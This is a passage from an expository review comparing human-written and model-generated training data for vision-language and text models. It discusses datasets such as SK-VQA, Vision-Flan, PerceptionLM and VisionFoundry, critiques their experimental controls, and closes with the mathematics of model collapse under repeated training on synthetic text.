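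Three of the researchers answered a sample of 100 questions themselves. They matched GPT-4's answers 77% of the time on average, and 87% of the time on questions that passed both filters. For 9% of the questions, at least two of them noted that the passage alone was enough to answer. The true share is probably much higher, because Llama-3-70B answered 7,891 of 10,744 test questions (73%) from the passages without seeing the images. In practice, a system might still need the image to find the right passage.

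### Templates and unique questions

Su, Luo and colleagues compare SK-VQA with three other datasets of questions that need outside knowledge. The shares of unique questions follow from their counts:

| Dataset | Questions | Unique questions | Share unique | Different words | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoSeek | 1,356,000 | 1,498 | 0.1% | 725 | 8.9 |
| Enc-VQA | 1,036,000 | 175,000 | 16.9% | 40,787 | 11.6 |
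| ViQuAE | 3,700 | 3,562 | 96.3% | 4,700 | 12.4 |
| SK-VQA | 2,006,489 | 1,928,336 | 96.1% | 138,372 | 12.7 |

For InfoSeek, people wrote templates and a program filled them with facts from Wikidata, a public database. A question such as "Who designed this building?" can then be used for every building in the dataset. InfoSeek also has 8,900 human-written test questions, which the count of 1,498 presumably excludes.

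Enc-VQA combines templates with a question-generation model and uses each question with up to five images. Its million entries contain about 221,000 different question-answer pairs, so at most about 21% of the questions can be unique. Its low score is mostly due to this reuse.

ViQuAE is the closest to free human writing, because it adapts questions that trivia enthusiasts wrote for the TriviaQA dataset. Its share of unique questions is nearly the same as that of SK-VQA, whose questions GPT-4 wrote. That share is harder to reach in SK-VQA, which is more than 500 times as large, because repeats become more likely as a set grows. But near-duplicates count as unique, as they do for captions.

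Vocabulary size also doesn't distinguish SK-VQA from ViQuAE once the amount of text is taken into account. SK-VQA has about 555 times as many words as ViQuAE. If ViQuAE grew to that size and its vocabulary followed Heaps' law, with an exponent *b* between 0.4 and 0.6, it would have between 59,000 and 208,000 different words. SK-VQA has 138,372, which is near the middle of that range. Scoring random samples of 3,700 questions from SK-VQA would give a much better comparison.

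### Training on SK-VQA

Su, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two multimodal language models on 140,000 to 220,000 questions from each of the three large datasets. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with brackets where a model had trained on the same dataset:

| Training questions | LLaVA-1.5: InfoSeek | LLaVA-1.5: Enc-VQA | LLaVA-1.5: ViQuAE | PaliGemma: InfoSeek | PaliGemma: Enc-VQA | PaliGemma: ViQuAE |
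|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 53.7 | 78.4 | 25.7 | 32.9 | 47.7 |
| InfoSeek | (68.7) | 38.7 | 69.9 | (66.6) | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| Enc-VQA | 31.4 | (88.8) | 55.6 | 35.8 | (83.3) | 65.2 |
| SK-VQA | 47.4 | 63.9 | 77.6 | 42.5 | 55.5 | 71.1 |
| SK-VQA, both filters | 47.6 | 72.3 | 79.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 72.0 |

Training on either of the older datasets made LLaVA worse on the others, while training on SK-VQA improved it on two of the three and left it about the same on the third. PaliGemma improved on all three with SK-VQA, although Enc-VQA helped it too.

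The researchers attribute these results to SK-VQA's diversity. That's plausible, since a model trained on the same few questions thousands of times could learn patterns that fail on other questions. But the datasets also differ in their images, passages and answers. Results from single training runs also seem noisy. With GPT-4's passages about Wikipedia images, the first filter raised LLaVA's accuracy on Enc-VQA from 54.0% to 67.4%, even though it removes only 17% of those questions.

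### Replacing human items step by step

*A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) tests human-written training data more directly, in a text-only experiment. It uses four fact-checking datasets, where a model judges whether a passage supports a claim, and four datasets of questions about passages. Annotators wrote much of this data, but GPT-3 drafted the WANLI items, which crowd workers then revised, and a model also generated some of the questions in QAConv.

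GPT-3.5 wrote one new item for each original, using the same passage and three random examples from the dataset. Left to itself, it wrote true claims about 90% of the time, so Ashok and May told it which label each claim should have. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on sets of constant size in which synthetic items replaced a growing share of the originals. All test items came from the original datasets. The table gives the BLEU scores of the model's answers against the expected ones:

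| Synthetic share | CoQA | FairyTaleQA | QAConv | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | 67.0 |
| 25% | 44.1 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 67.2 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 39.2 | 33.1 | 63.1 |
| 75% | 46.4 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 67.4 |
| 90% | 44.5 | 38.1 | 34.8 | 71.0 |
| 100% | 18.2 | 30.1 | 30.2 | 62.1 |

Replacing 90% of the human items made little difference, and on ROPES the score even rose. Replacing the last 10% lowered every score.

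Ashok and May then looked more closely at the end of this range, using 5,000 training items and three runs per dataset. Replacing 125 synthetic items with human ones improved all twelve question-answering runs. The average gain was 2 points on QAConv, 9 on FairyTaleQA, 10 on ROPES and 19 on CoQA. Replacing 250 items brought no consistent further gain.

The benefit arrives quickly and then stops, which suggests that the model learned the dataset's conventions, such as answer length. GPT-3.5's answers were longer than the human ones. On QAConv, going from 90% to 100% synthetic data cut exact matches from 29.0% to 23.5%. String inclusion, which presumably counts answers that contain the expected one, fell only from 36.0% to 34.3%. The model may often have given the right answer with extra words around it.

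The large drop on CoQA may instead have occurred because the CoQA model trained only on synthetic data gave blank or garbled answers to many questions. Its average BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was 53, while every other model in the table scored between about 80 and 97.

Conventions can't explain all of the advantage of human items, though. In another test, Ashok and May trained on two fact-checking datasets and tested on a third. Accuracy still fell by 6 to 7 points between all-human and all-synthetic training data, but it fell gradually, with no sharp drop when the last human items were replaced. A handful of human items therefore helped disproportionately only when they came from the same dataset as the test.

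### How many synthetic items a human item is worth

To put a value on human data, Ashok and May trained models on purely synthetic sets of different sizes *x* and fitted the curve *y* = *a*₀ + *a*₁ log *x* to the scores. They then added 200 human items to a synthetic set, measured the new score *y*\*, and calculated how much synthetic data would be needed to reach it:

$$x^*=\exp\left(\frac{y^*-a_0}{a_1}\right)$$

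The median estimate was 237 additional synthetic items for FEVER, 6,006 for ROPES, 16,905 for WANLI and 36,901 for FairyTaleQA. That makes one human item on WANLI worth about 85 synthetic ones, so buying it would make sense if it cost less than 85 times as much as a synthetic item.

These estimates are very sensitive to small changes in the score. If ten times as much synthetic data adds 2 points, a gain of 1 point corresponds to 3.2 times as much data, and a gain of 3 points to 32 times as much. The mean estimate for FairyTaleQA is 282,000, nearly eight times the median, and Ashok and May sensibly don't take it literally.

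### What duplicate counts missed

The synthetic items did not train worse models because they were obviously repetitive. These are the percentages of duplicates and of overlapping four-word sequences among the claims or questions:

| Dataset | Duplicates, synthetic | Duplicates, human | Four-word overlap, synthetic | Four-word overlap, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 5.5 | 20.3 | 35.8 | 42.8 |
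| WANLI | 0.2 | 1.2 | 15.2 | 20.1 |
| SciFact | 0.0 | 9.9 | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| FACTIFY | 0.3 | 14.9 | 14.5 | 23.9 |
| NarrativeQA | 3.9 | 1.4 | 30.9 | 8.3 |
| CoQA | 0.5 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| FairyTaleQA | 2.3 | 0.2 | 22.6 | 16.9 |
| ROPES | 2.4 | 1.4 | 28.7 | 41.4 |

On the four fact-checking datasets, the synthetic claims were more varied by both measures, but models trained on them performed worse. The results for questions were more mixed.

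Both measures compare the items only with each other, not with the passages. Ashok and May also compared each item with the sentences of its passage and found that GPT-3.5 copied much more of the wording than people did. Suppose a passage says that a bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of work. A model can answer "When did the bridge open after eight years of work?" by matching words, because the question repeats most of the sentence, but it needs some understanding to answer "How long did it take to build?" A thousand questions copied from a thousand passages would look very diverse, even though a model could learn from all of them to answer by matching words.

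Copying may explain part of the difference, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. Ashok and May judged the quality of the synthetic items by their diversity and reported no error rate for the labels and answers. Wrong labels would also produce worse models without affecting the diversity scores.

Training data with less varied questions can still produce better models. In *Winning Big with Small Models*, a 2025 study of question answering about products, synthetic questions were more alike in meaning than crowdsourced ones, but models trained on the synthetic data could give more accurate and generally better answers. Language models had also written the answers in that data, so better answers may have made up for the less varied questions. *Synthetic Data RL* (2025) found that synthetic items matched or beat human-annotated ones in reinforcement learning with 100, 300 or 1,000 items.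 Its method selected synthetic items of suitable difficulty, and this selection may have mattered more than who wrote them.

### What people and models ask about

Ashok and May also found that GPT-3.5 drew its questions from more varied parts of the passages, while people strongly favoured the beginning. Asking about the first few sentences can save an annotator time. *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the same difference between crowd workers and four newer models. However, in a smaller test with three documents, *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) found that models favoured the beginning and the end.

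Zhang and colleagues had each model write 1,024 questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared them with TriviaQA and with HotpotQA, for which crowd workers wrote questions that combine several passages. GPT-4o sorted all the questions into ten types, five of which appear here as percentages:

| | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | Four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did or made something | 34.2 | 39.7 | 9.3–14.8 |
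| General "which" or "what" questions | 34.5 | 15.0 | 6.1–8.8 |
| Specific facts and figures | 10.5 | 9.5 | 18.3–30.5 |
| Descriptions and explanations | 3.0 | 1.5 | 27.1–44.7 |
| Events and outcomes | 0.2 | 0.8 | 9.6–14.1 |
| Standard deviation of length, in words | 6.5 | 10.0 | 3.6–5.6 |

The models' questions are about different things from people's, but they don't obviously cover a narrower range. The effective number of question types, calculated in the same way as caption sampling perplexity, is 4.7 for TriviaQA and 6.2 for HotpotQA, the human datasets, and between 5.1 and 5.9 for the models. The models' questions vary less in length and need longer answers, of about 7 to 14 words even after shortening, compared with 2 for the human datasets.

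Questions spread evenly across sources may not match what users want to know. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) compared 1,851 synthetic questions with 165 real ones from students. The three most common sources accounted for 44.4% of the students' questions and 15.1% of the synthetic ones. The students' questions averaged 6.8 words, compared with 15.7 for the synthetic ones. A search system put a correct source among its first five results for about 90% of the synthetic questions and 53% of the real ones. Random samples of 165 synthetic questions gave nearly the same result as the full set, so the difference in the number of questions doesn't explain the gap.

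### Tests with images and video

*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 100,000 conversations that users had with chatbots about images, and separately on 100,000 examples from the GPT-4 data that Liu and colleagues made for LLaVA. The model trained on users' conversations scored 43.0% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, while the other scored 27.9%. On WildVision-Bench, which measures how well people would like the answers, the first model scored 56.9 and the second 10.4.

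This is weak evidence that people ask better questions. The users also chose different images, including many diagrams and homework problems. The answers to their questions came from 16 strong models, while GPT-4 wrote the LLaVA answers without seeing the images. A fair test would use the same images and have one model answer both sets of questions.

Templates can work well in video training. *Chain-of-Frames* (2025) trained a model on equal amounts of data from real videos and from synthetic videos with template-based text. The synthetic set gave better results on most benchmarks, perhaps because the exact number of objects in a program-generated video is known. Combining both sets worked best on all but one benchmark.

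More varied synthetic questions may also let training benefit from larger datasets. Acuna, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Long Grounded Thoughts*, found that a language model given only detailed captions repeatedly wrote questions about the same prominent objects. They therefore ran an object detector on each image and had the language model write a question about each detected object from the caption and the object's coordinates. The average similarity between questions fell from 0.82 to 0.61. Performance kept improving beyond a million of these questions, but levelled off early with questions written from captions alone.

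The coordinates add information about the image, so the change goes beyond wording. But the benefit was modest in the main comparison. After ordinary fine-tuning, the new model averaged 72.6 over five benchmarks, while a model trained on the older caption-based questions, possibly with an additional training stage, averaged 72.9. The new model reached 74.6 only after further stages of training.

Filtering can remove questions that don't require the image or video. For a small set of questions about long videos, *Ambient @ EgoLongQA 2026* (2026) rejected those that a model could answer without the video and those whose evidence wasn't visible. Only 26% passed. Training on these 943 questions doubled a small model's accuracy on unseen videos, from 27.1% to 54.3%.

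Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A High-Quality Text-Rich Image Instruction Tuning Dataset via Hybrid Instruction Generation*, divided the work between people and a model. Annotators described posters, magazine covers and other images that contain text, and GPT-4o used their captions to write questions and answers. To filter the results, the researchers used a model's prediction loss *s*, which is low when the model finds a text predictable. For a question *Q*, an answer *A* and an image *I*, the score is

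$$\frac{s(Q,A\mid I)}{s(Q,A)}\times\frac{s(A\mid Q)}{s(A)}$$

The first ratio is low if seeing the image makes the question and answer more predictable, and the second is low if the question makes the answer more predictable. Zhou and colleagues discarded the 70% of pairs with the highest scores. Models trained on the resulting data did better than models trained on questions generated without annotators' help, though the strict filter may explain part of the difference. The filter could also reduce variety, because an unusual but valid question is harder to predict from the image than an obvious one.

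## Human-labelled and synthetic instruction data in Vision-Flan and PerceptionLM

Question-answer pairs are one kind of instruction data, which teaches a multimodal language model to do what a user asks. Each example has an image or video, a request and a response. The request can be a question or an instruction to transcribe all the text on a shop sign, name the painter of a still life or write a caption in a cheerful tone.

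Instruction data can vary in its wording or in its tasks. "How many dogs are there?" and "Count the dogs in this picture" are two wordings of the same task. Replacing "colour" with "breed" in "What colour is the dog?" changes only one word, but answering the new question requires a different skill.

### Three kinds of request from GPT-4

For the first stage of LLaVA's training, Liu and colleagues paired existing captions with requests for a description, but they thought such data lacked diversity and reasoning. For the second stage, GPT-4 wrote 158,000 examples from the annotations of COCO photographs: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 long descriptions and 77,000 questions that need reasoning. People wrote only a few sample responses for the prompts.

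Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA on several combinations of these types. The score is GPT-4's rating of LLaVA's answers as a percentage of its rating of its own answers, and the sizes follow from the counts above:

| Training data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction data | 0 | 21.5 |
| Conversations | 58,000 | 73.8 |
| Conversations, 5% of descriptions, 10% of reasoning | about 67,000 | 80.5 |
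| Descriptions and reasoning | 100,000 | 81.9 |
| All three types | 158,000 | 85.1 |

Adding about 9,000 examples of the other two types to the conversations raised the score by 6.7 points, and adding the remaining 91,000 raised it by another 4.6. A small amount of a new type of request therefore seems to help more than a large amount of types already included. But the test has only 90 questions about 30 photographs, and GPT-4 wrote the questions in the same way as the training data. A model could also score well just by writing like GPT-4.

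*To See is to Believe* (2023) shows incorrect training pairs from this dataset and replaces the dataset with text from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. Combining the old and new data improved the overall results further, so the old text was still useful despite its errors.

### 187 tasks from academic datasets

In *Vision-Flan*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to increase the number of tasks instead. They collected existing academic datasets, whose labels supply the answers, and hired seven computer science graduate students to process the data and write instructions. The students and two senior researchers also devised new tasks from the existing labels. For example, they used COCO's object labels to make a task where the model picks the object from a list that appears in the photograph. They solved 20 examples of each new task and kept the task only if their answers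 matched the labels.

Vision-Flan contains 187 tasks with up to 10,000 examples each, about 1.66 million in total. Every image in a task has the same instruction, although some tasks add a separate question. The instructions are therefore far more repetitive than GPT-4's conversations, but they cover many more skills. Xu and colleagues count only three tasks in the LLaVA data.

Xu and colleagues trained some models on a few tasks with many examples each and others on all 187 tasks with few examples each, to separate the effect of the number of tasks from that of the amount of data. MMBench, MME and MMMU test a range of abilities, while POPE tests whether a model wrongly identifies objects as present in an image.

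| Test | 10 tasks, 10,000 examples each | 187 tasks, 500 examples each | 20 tasks, 10,000 examples each | 187 tasks, 1,000 examples each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 58.3 | 58.8 | 58.8 | 63.5 |
| MME | 723.9 | 1314.3 | 897.3 | 1373.5 |
| POPE | 81.0 | 83.3 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
| MMMU | 32.6 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.7 |

All eight comparisons favour more tasks, even though the sets with 187 tasks are slightly smaller (at most 93,500 and 187,000 examples, against 100,000 and 200,000). Most of the differences are small, except on MME. The same model scored 936.3 on MME before any instruction tuning, so training on 10 or 20 tasks made it worse. Training on 187 tasks may help partly by preventing this decline.

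Going from 10 tasks to 187 also adds new kinds of images and answers, and makes it more likely that some task resembles a benchmark. The results also depend on which 10 tasks are chosen, and Xu and colleagues report only one result for each setting.

Later experiments also found benefits from adding task types. *TaskGalaxy* (2025) kept the total at 100,000 examples and raised the number of task types from 2,000 to 19,227, leaving about five examples per type. Scores rose on five benchmarks, including tests on charts and diagrams. *Personalized Vision via Visual In-Context Learning* (2025) trained a model that infers a visual task from example images. With 10 training tasks, results on unfamiliar tasks improved up to 20 examples per task, then got worse. Adding tasks kept improving results up to 20 tasks, the most tested.

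### What 1,000 GPT-4 examples changed

Xu and colleagues also measured what GPT-4's text adds to human-labelled data. They trained a model on Vision-Flan, then trained it further on 1,000 examples from the LLaVA data. For comparison, they trained other models on a mix of both datasets. LLaVA-Bench and MM-Vet both test free-form answers.

| Training data | MME | LLaVA-Bench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
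| Vision-Flan only | 1537.8 | 38.5 | 33.4 |
| Vision-Flan, then 1,000 GPT-4 examples | 1490.6 | 78.3 | 38.0 |
| Vision-Flan mixed with 1,000 GPT-4 examples | 1364.0 | 52.7 | 36.6 |
| Vision-Flan mixed with 158,000 GPT-4 examples | 1317.9 | 63.9 | 36.8 |

The model trained only on Vision-Flan gives very short answers, because most answers in academic datasets are a few words long. A second round of training on only 1,000 GPT-4 examples doubled its LLaVA-Bench score, much as a few human items taught text models a dataset's conventions in Ashok and May's experiments. Using more than 1,000 lowered the score again. The model's MME score did not rise with any amount of GPT-4 data, up to all 158,000 examples.

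More GPT-4 data also made the model answer "Yes" more often, even when asked about objects that weren't in the image. Liu and colleagues had noticed a similar error in LLaVA. It said there was strawberry-flavoured yogurt in a fridge that contained strawberries and yogurt.

Xu and colleagues conclude that training on GPT-4's text mainly makes a model answer in a form that people prefer, and adds little to its abilities. The MME results support the claim about abilities. The evidence about people's preferences is weaker, because GPT-4, rather than people, rates the answers in LLaVA-Bench. The LLaVA-Bench results show that 1,000 examples of GPT-4's writing can teach a model to write in a way that GPT-4 rates highly.

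The mixtures probably did worse partly because the model saw the GPT-4 examples less often. The second round had 128 steps of 64 examples, so the model saw each of the 1,000 GPT-4 examples about eight times, after training on everything else. In the smaller mixture, only about one example in 1,665 came from GPT-4. But seeing them less often doesn't explain the larger mixture's low scores, so the order of training seems to matter too.

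None of this shows that human-written instructions are generally better than synthetic ones. Vision-Flan has 187 tasks with mostly short answers from labelled images, while the LLaVA data has three tasks with long answers from a model that couldn't see the images. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4V write examples for the same 187 tasks. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that data from models that can see the images might have different effects.

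### Scaling synthetic data in PerceptionLM

In *PerceptionLM*, Cho, Madotto and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model could improve with a much larger amount of synthetic data. They generated about 66.1 million examples using only open models, so that hidden knowledge from a proprietary model could not explain the results.

A Llama model wrote captions for natural images. For documents and charts, a language model wrote questions and answers from the text in the image, sometimes with a caption as well. The pipeline cut videos into clips of about 30 seconds, Llama captioned selected frames, and an early version of PerceptionLM captioned the whole clip. A language model then merged these captions with any existing information about the video and wrote questions and answers from the result.

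Cho and colleagues trained models of three sizes and measured their errors every two million examples. To the best results at each level of computation, they fitted a power law,

$$\text{Error}=(\beta\times C)^{\alpha}$$

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations used in training and β is a constant. The exponent α is negative, and the further it is from zero, the faster the error falls. Ten times as much computation multiplies the error by 10^α:

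| Tests | α | Error after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Text, charts and documents | −0.20 | 63% of the original |
| Established video questions | −0.15 | 71% |
| Natural images | −0.11 | 78% |
| Harder video tasks | −0.03 | 93% |

If these curves continued, halving the error would take 32 times the computation for documents, about 100 times for the established video questions and about ten billion times for the harder ones. The harder questions are about details of an action, when it happens or something in a very long video, while an established question might be only about what is going on.

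Cho and colleagues suggest that performance on document questions improves so quickly because answering them is close to transcription, where each piece of the image corresponds to a piece of text. For the harder video tasks, they suspect that their pipeline's starting data lacked the necessary knowledge. That would fit the reporting bias that Kamath and colleagues found in captions, which rarely mention time. If no caption mentions which way a hand turned, a language model that writes questions from the captions can't write one about it without guessing.

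The models may also have received too few frames from each video. At this stage they took at most 16, which is very few for counting quick movements or searching a long film, and better text can't teach a model to recognise a movement that falls between the frames. On the established video questions, using 16 frames instead of eight lowered the error from 32.2 to 30.2 with the same amount of computation.

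The exponents also don't isolate the effect of synthetic text, because computation grows with the size of the model as well as the number of examples, and the training data included about 6.5 million human-labelled examples. Cho and colleagues also trained models on four million human-labelled examples without synthetic data. The models trained with synthetic data did better, by more than 10 points on every document benchmark, but they also had far more training data.

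### Human answers to synthetic questions

To improve on the harder tasks, Cho and colleagues collected 2.4 million question-answer pairs about the details of actions. They describe this data as human-annotated, but models wrote the questions. A language model wrote the first set from only the name of an action and some information about the video, such as the overall activity. A model with access to the video then wrote more specific questions, and another language model used the existing answers to write questions about further details. A typical question is "Where are the tomatoes positioned prior to being cut?"

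Annotators who watched the clips wrote 82.2% of the answers in the training set from scratch and approved a model's answer for the other 17.8%. They could reject irrelevant or unanswerable questions. The data therefore combines varied synthetic questions with information people took from the videos.

For a separate dataset, people wrote the captions themselves. Some annotators chose a person, animal or object that moved in an interesting way and marked its outline throughout the video. Others described what it did and when. Cho and colleagues turned these descriptions into 476,200 training examples.

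They then fine-tuned a mid-sized model on about four million existing examples, with and without the new data. The "own" tests come from the same collection effort as the new data, and the outside test scores are averages over other researchers' benchmarks.

| Training data | Action details, own test | Action details, five outside tests | Smart-glasses questions | Regions and times, own tests | Space and time, four outside tests |
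|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | 39.7 | 42.2 | 34.4 | 6.6 | 50.6 |
| Synthetic | 49.8 | 48.8 | 35.9 | 14.7 | 56.1 |
| Synthetic and human answers | 62.9 | 50.1 | 43.2 | 15.2 | 58.3 |
| Synthetic and human captions | 49.9 | 48.6 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 62.9 |
| All | 63.6 | 50.2 | 44.0 | 42.2 | 64.3 |

The human answers raised the score on their own test by 13.1 points, but by only 1.3 points on the five outside tests. Synthetic data had raised the score on those five tests by 6.6 points. Four of them are among the harder video tasks with the nearly flat curve, so synthetic data did help with harder tasks, even if adding more brought little further improvement.

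The smart-glasses test gives the best evidence that the human answers help. People wore camera glasses while shopping, cooking or walking, and asked spontaneous questions about what they saw. Neither the videos nor the questions came from the training data, but training on the human answers still raised accuracy from 35.9% to 43.2%.

The human captions raised the average score on four outside tests of space and time from 56.1 to 62.9. In one of these tests, the model must find when an event happens in a video, which is also one of the tasks that Cho and colleagues built from the captions. A large gain on that test alone could account for most of the rise in the average.

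These results show that the new data helped, but not that people had to write it, because it also introduced tasks that were rare in the existing data and made the training set larger. A direct test of the human contribution would keep the questions and replace people's answers with a model's. Cho and colleagues had trained such a model on a million human answers to draft answers for the annotators.

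### Synthetic problems that beat real ones

Both the text and the images in *R1-SyntheticVL* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) are synthetic. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, write new problems in mathematics, science and chart reading, based on an example or a description of a task. They might change the numbers in a problem, swap what is given with what is asked, or turn a problem about colliding billiard balls into one about colliding cars. The image generator Nano Banana Pro then draws the picture.

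The same four models try to solve each problem, and Zhang and colleagues discard it if none of them reaches the expected answer. When only some succeed, the pipeline uses the problem to revise its instructions so that later problems are harder. The finished dataset has 20,000 problems.

Zhang and colleagues compared 2,000 of these with 2,000 real problems from the MM-Eureka dataset, using the same 7-billion-parameter model and the same settings. The scores are for MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images:

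| Training data | Problems | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.2 |
| Real | 2,000 | 72.2 |
| Synthetic | 2,000 | 73.3 |
| Real and synthetic | 4,000 | 74.6 |
| Synthetic | 20,000 | 75.6 |

A lead of 1.1 points on one benchmark is too small to show that synthetic problems are better, but they were at least about as useful as the real ones. Zhang and colleagues think the mixture did best because the synthetic problems add reasoning patterns missing from the real ones. However, the mixture is also twice as large, and adding more synthetic problems alone raises the score. Training on 4,000 synthetic problems would show whether the real ones contributed anything that more synthetic data couldn't.

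Zhang and colleagues' other results don't isolate the effect of variety either. Problems made directly with the image generator gave 70.8. Generating them with the four models raised this to 73.0, discarding unsolvable problems raised it to 74.6, and making later problems harder raised it to 75.6. But the step with four models also added an analysis of each example and a plan for changing it, and they don't compare it with one model following the same steps. They also don't measure the diversity of the problems.

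The training method also makes this experiment hard to compare with Vision-Flan. Zhang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes eight solutions to each problem and the training rewards correct final answers in the right format. The model never imitates the wording of a synthetic solution, so stock phrases and long answers in the data harm it much less. This method works only for problems whose answers a program can check.

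### Ten perception tasks in VisionFoundry

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) also generated its images, but for simpler questions about what is visible. Its pipeline needs only the name of a task, such as depth order. GPT-5.2 writes a question, its answer and a detailed description of a picture in which that answer is correct. An image generator draws the picture, and Gemini 3 Pro checks it against a statement such as "The red cube is to the left of the blue sphere".

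In a manual check of 140 attempts, the filter kept 100, of which 99 were correct. Of the 40 it rejected, 10 were correct. The final dataset has 1,000 examples for each of 10 tasks. Zhou and colleagues made the questions short and unambiguous and did not try to maximise linguistic diversity.

Fine-tuning a small Qwen model on all 10,000 examples raised its accuracy on CV-Bench-3D, a test of depth and distance, from 66.0% to 76.5%. On five tests of general understanding and reasoning, its scores changed by 1.2 points or less. Across training sets of 500 to 10,000 examples, performance on perception tests generally rose with the amount of data and was still rising at 10,000.

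Zhou and colleagues also trained 10 models, each on 1,000 examples of a single task. These models scored between 71.5% and 74.0% on CV-Bench-3D, so one task was enough for at least half of the gain. The choice of task mattered surprisingly little. Training on questions about colour and appearance gave 73.7%, while training on depth order gave 72.4%. The models may have learned something common to all the tasks, such as how to give a short answer based on the image. The full dataset did better than any single task, but it is also ten times as large.

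Training on a mixture of 2,000 VisionFoundry examples and 2,000 LLaVA examples gave better results on perception tests than training on 4,000 LLaVA examples. Zhou and colleagues call the LLaVA data "natural", but only the photographs are, since GPT-4 wrote the text. The experiment compares two kinds of synthetic text and does not test human writing.

Two of their controls hold more factors constant. In the first, which used 1,000 examples of one task, filtered data did better than unfiltered data by 0.3 to 2.6 points on five tests, which suggests that accuracy matters separately from variety. In the second, two models trained on the same questions and answers, but one used photographs and the other used images generated from captions of those photographs. The generated images gave better results, including a 2.6-point advantage on CV-Bench-3D, perhaps because the questions came from the same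 captions and so fit those images more closely.

VisionFoundry's success doesn't contradict the flat curve in PerceptionLM. Captions often leave out position and depth, just as they leave out movement, but Zhou and colleagues' pipeline chooses the answer first and then makes an image to match. Cho and colleagues' pipeline had to extract the answer from an existing video, so its weakness on harder tasks may come from missing information rather than from the text being model-written. The two experiments also differ in size, and improvement up to 10,000 examples doesn't show what would happen at 66 million.

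### What to hold fixed

Vision-Flan's test holds the amount of data constant, but leaves other explanations for the benefit of more tasks. *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds* (2026) adds two useful controls, in an artificial setting with small models. When the test task is finding the number before a given one, it removes the most similar tasks from training, such as finding the number after. It also trains a model on 16 tasks for longer, so that each task appears as often as it does in training on eight tasks.

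The first control would be especially useful for Vision-Flan, where some of the 187 tasks may closely resemble the benchmarks. The second matters less there because, with the total number of examples held constant, the model trained on 187 tasks saw far fewer examples of each task than models trained on fewer tasks, and still did better.

The difficulty of each example also needs to stay the same. In *Visual Compositional Tuning* (2025), a model wrote questions that each combine several visual skills. Training on these questions matched the average performance of training on LLaVA's later set of 665,000 examples, with a tenth as much data. A question that requires a model to find an object, read its label and compare its size with another's may teach more than three simple questions would, but counting tasks or measuring the variety of wording would not show this difference.

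A clean test of task diversity would change only the number of tasks and keep the same images, question difficulty and answer format, with all answers checked. To test wording, researchers could keep the tasks and answers fixed and compare one instruction per task with many paraphrases. To compare human and synthetic writing, they could have people and a model write requests for the same images and tasks, then use the same checked source for all the answers. Each version would need several training runs, because many of the differences in these experiments are only a point or two.

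## Repeated training on synthetic text and model collapse

Nearly all the experiments so far involved a single round, in which one model learned from text that another wrote. The process can also be repeated, with each new model learning from the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that indiscriminate training of this kind causes lasting defects, starting with the loss of rare content. They call this model collapse, and found it in language models, a type of image generator and simple statistical models.

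### How rare words disappear

Suppose a captioning model learns from human-written captions, a few of which mention a heron, and then generates a new set of captions. A second model learns only from that set, a third learns only from the second model's captions, and so on.

Shumailov and colleagues trace the damage to three kinds of error, which Xie and Hu (2026) also list in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples, in which a word such as "heron" may not appear. Functional expressivity error arises when a model is too simple to represent the original text exactly, and functional approximation error arises when training doesn't find the best version of the model. The way a model generates text can add to the damage. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ForTIFAI* that even a perfect model would overproduce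 common phrases if it always chose the most probable words.

Sampling alone is enough to cause collapse. If "heron" has a probability of 0.001 and the captioner writes 1,000 words, the chance that "heron" is not among them is

$$0.999^{1000}\approx 0.37$$

A model that simply counts words would then give "heron" a probability of zero, and no later model could bring it back. (Neural networks don't assign a probability of exactly zero, but a very low one has much the same effect.) The word could instead come up once (37% of the time), twice (18%) or more often (8%), so its average frequency stays the same. But because losses are permanent and a word that has become more common can still disappear later, about 84% of the words that started at this frequency are gone after ten generations of 1,000 words each.

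The same thing happens to quantities that vary continuously, such as the brightness of an image. Take a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), draw *n* samples, and fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is a little too small on average:

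$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma^2_{t+1}\mid\sigma^2_t\right]=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma^2_t$$

With 100 samples, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so 100 generations keep 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The median run keeps only about 13%, since a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average.

Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, derived a similar formula for a simple language model that predicts the next word in a given context. Let *S* be the sum of the squared word probabilities, which is the chance that two words drawn at random are the same. After *m* generations with *n* samples each, its expected value satisfies

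$$1-S_m=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^m(1-S_0)$$

The chance that two words differ therefore shrinks by the same factor as the Gaussian's variance. Eventually only one word is left, and the chance that it is "heron" is 0.001, the word's original probability.

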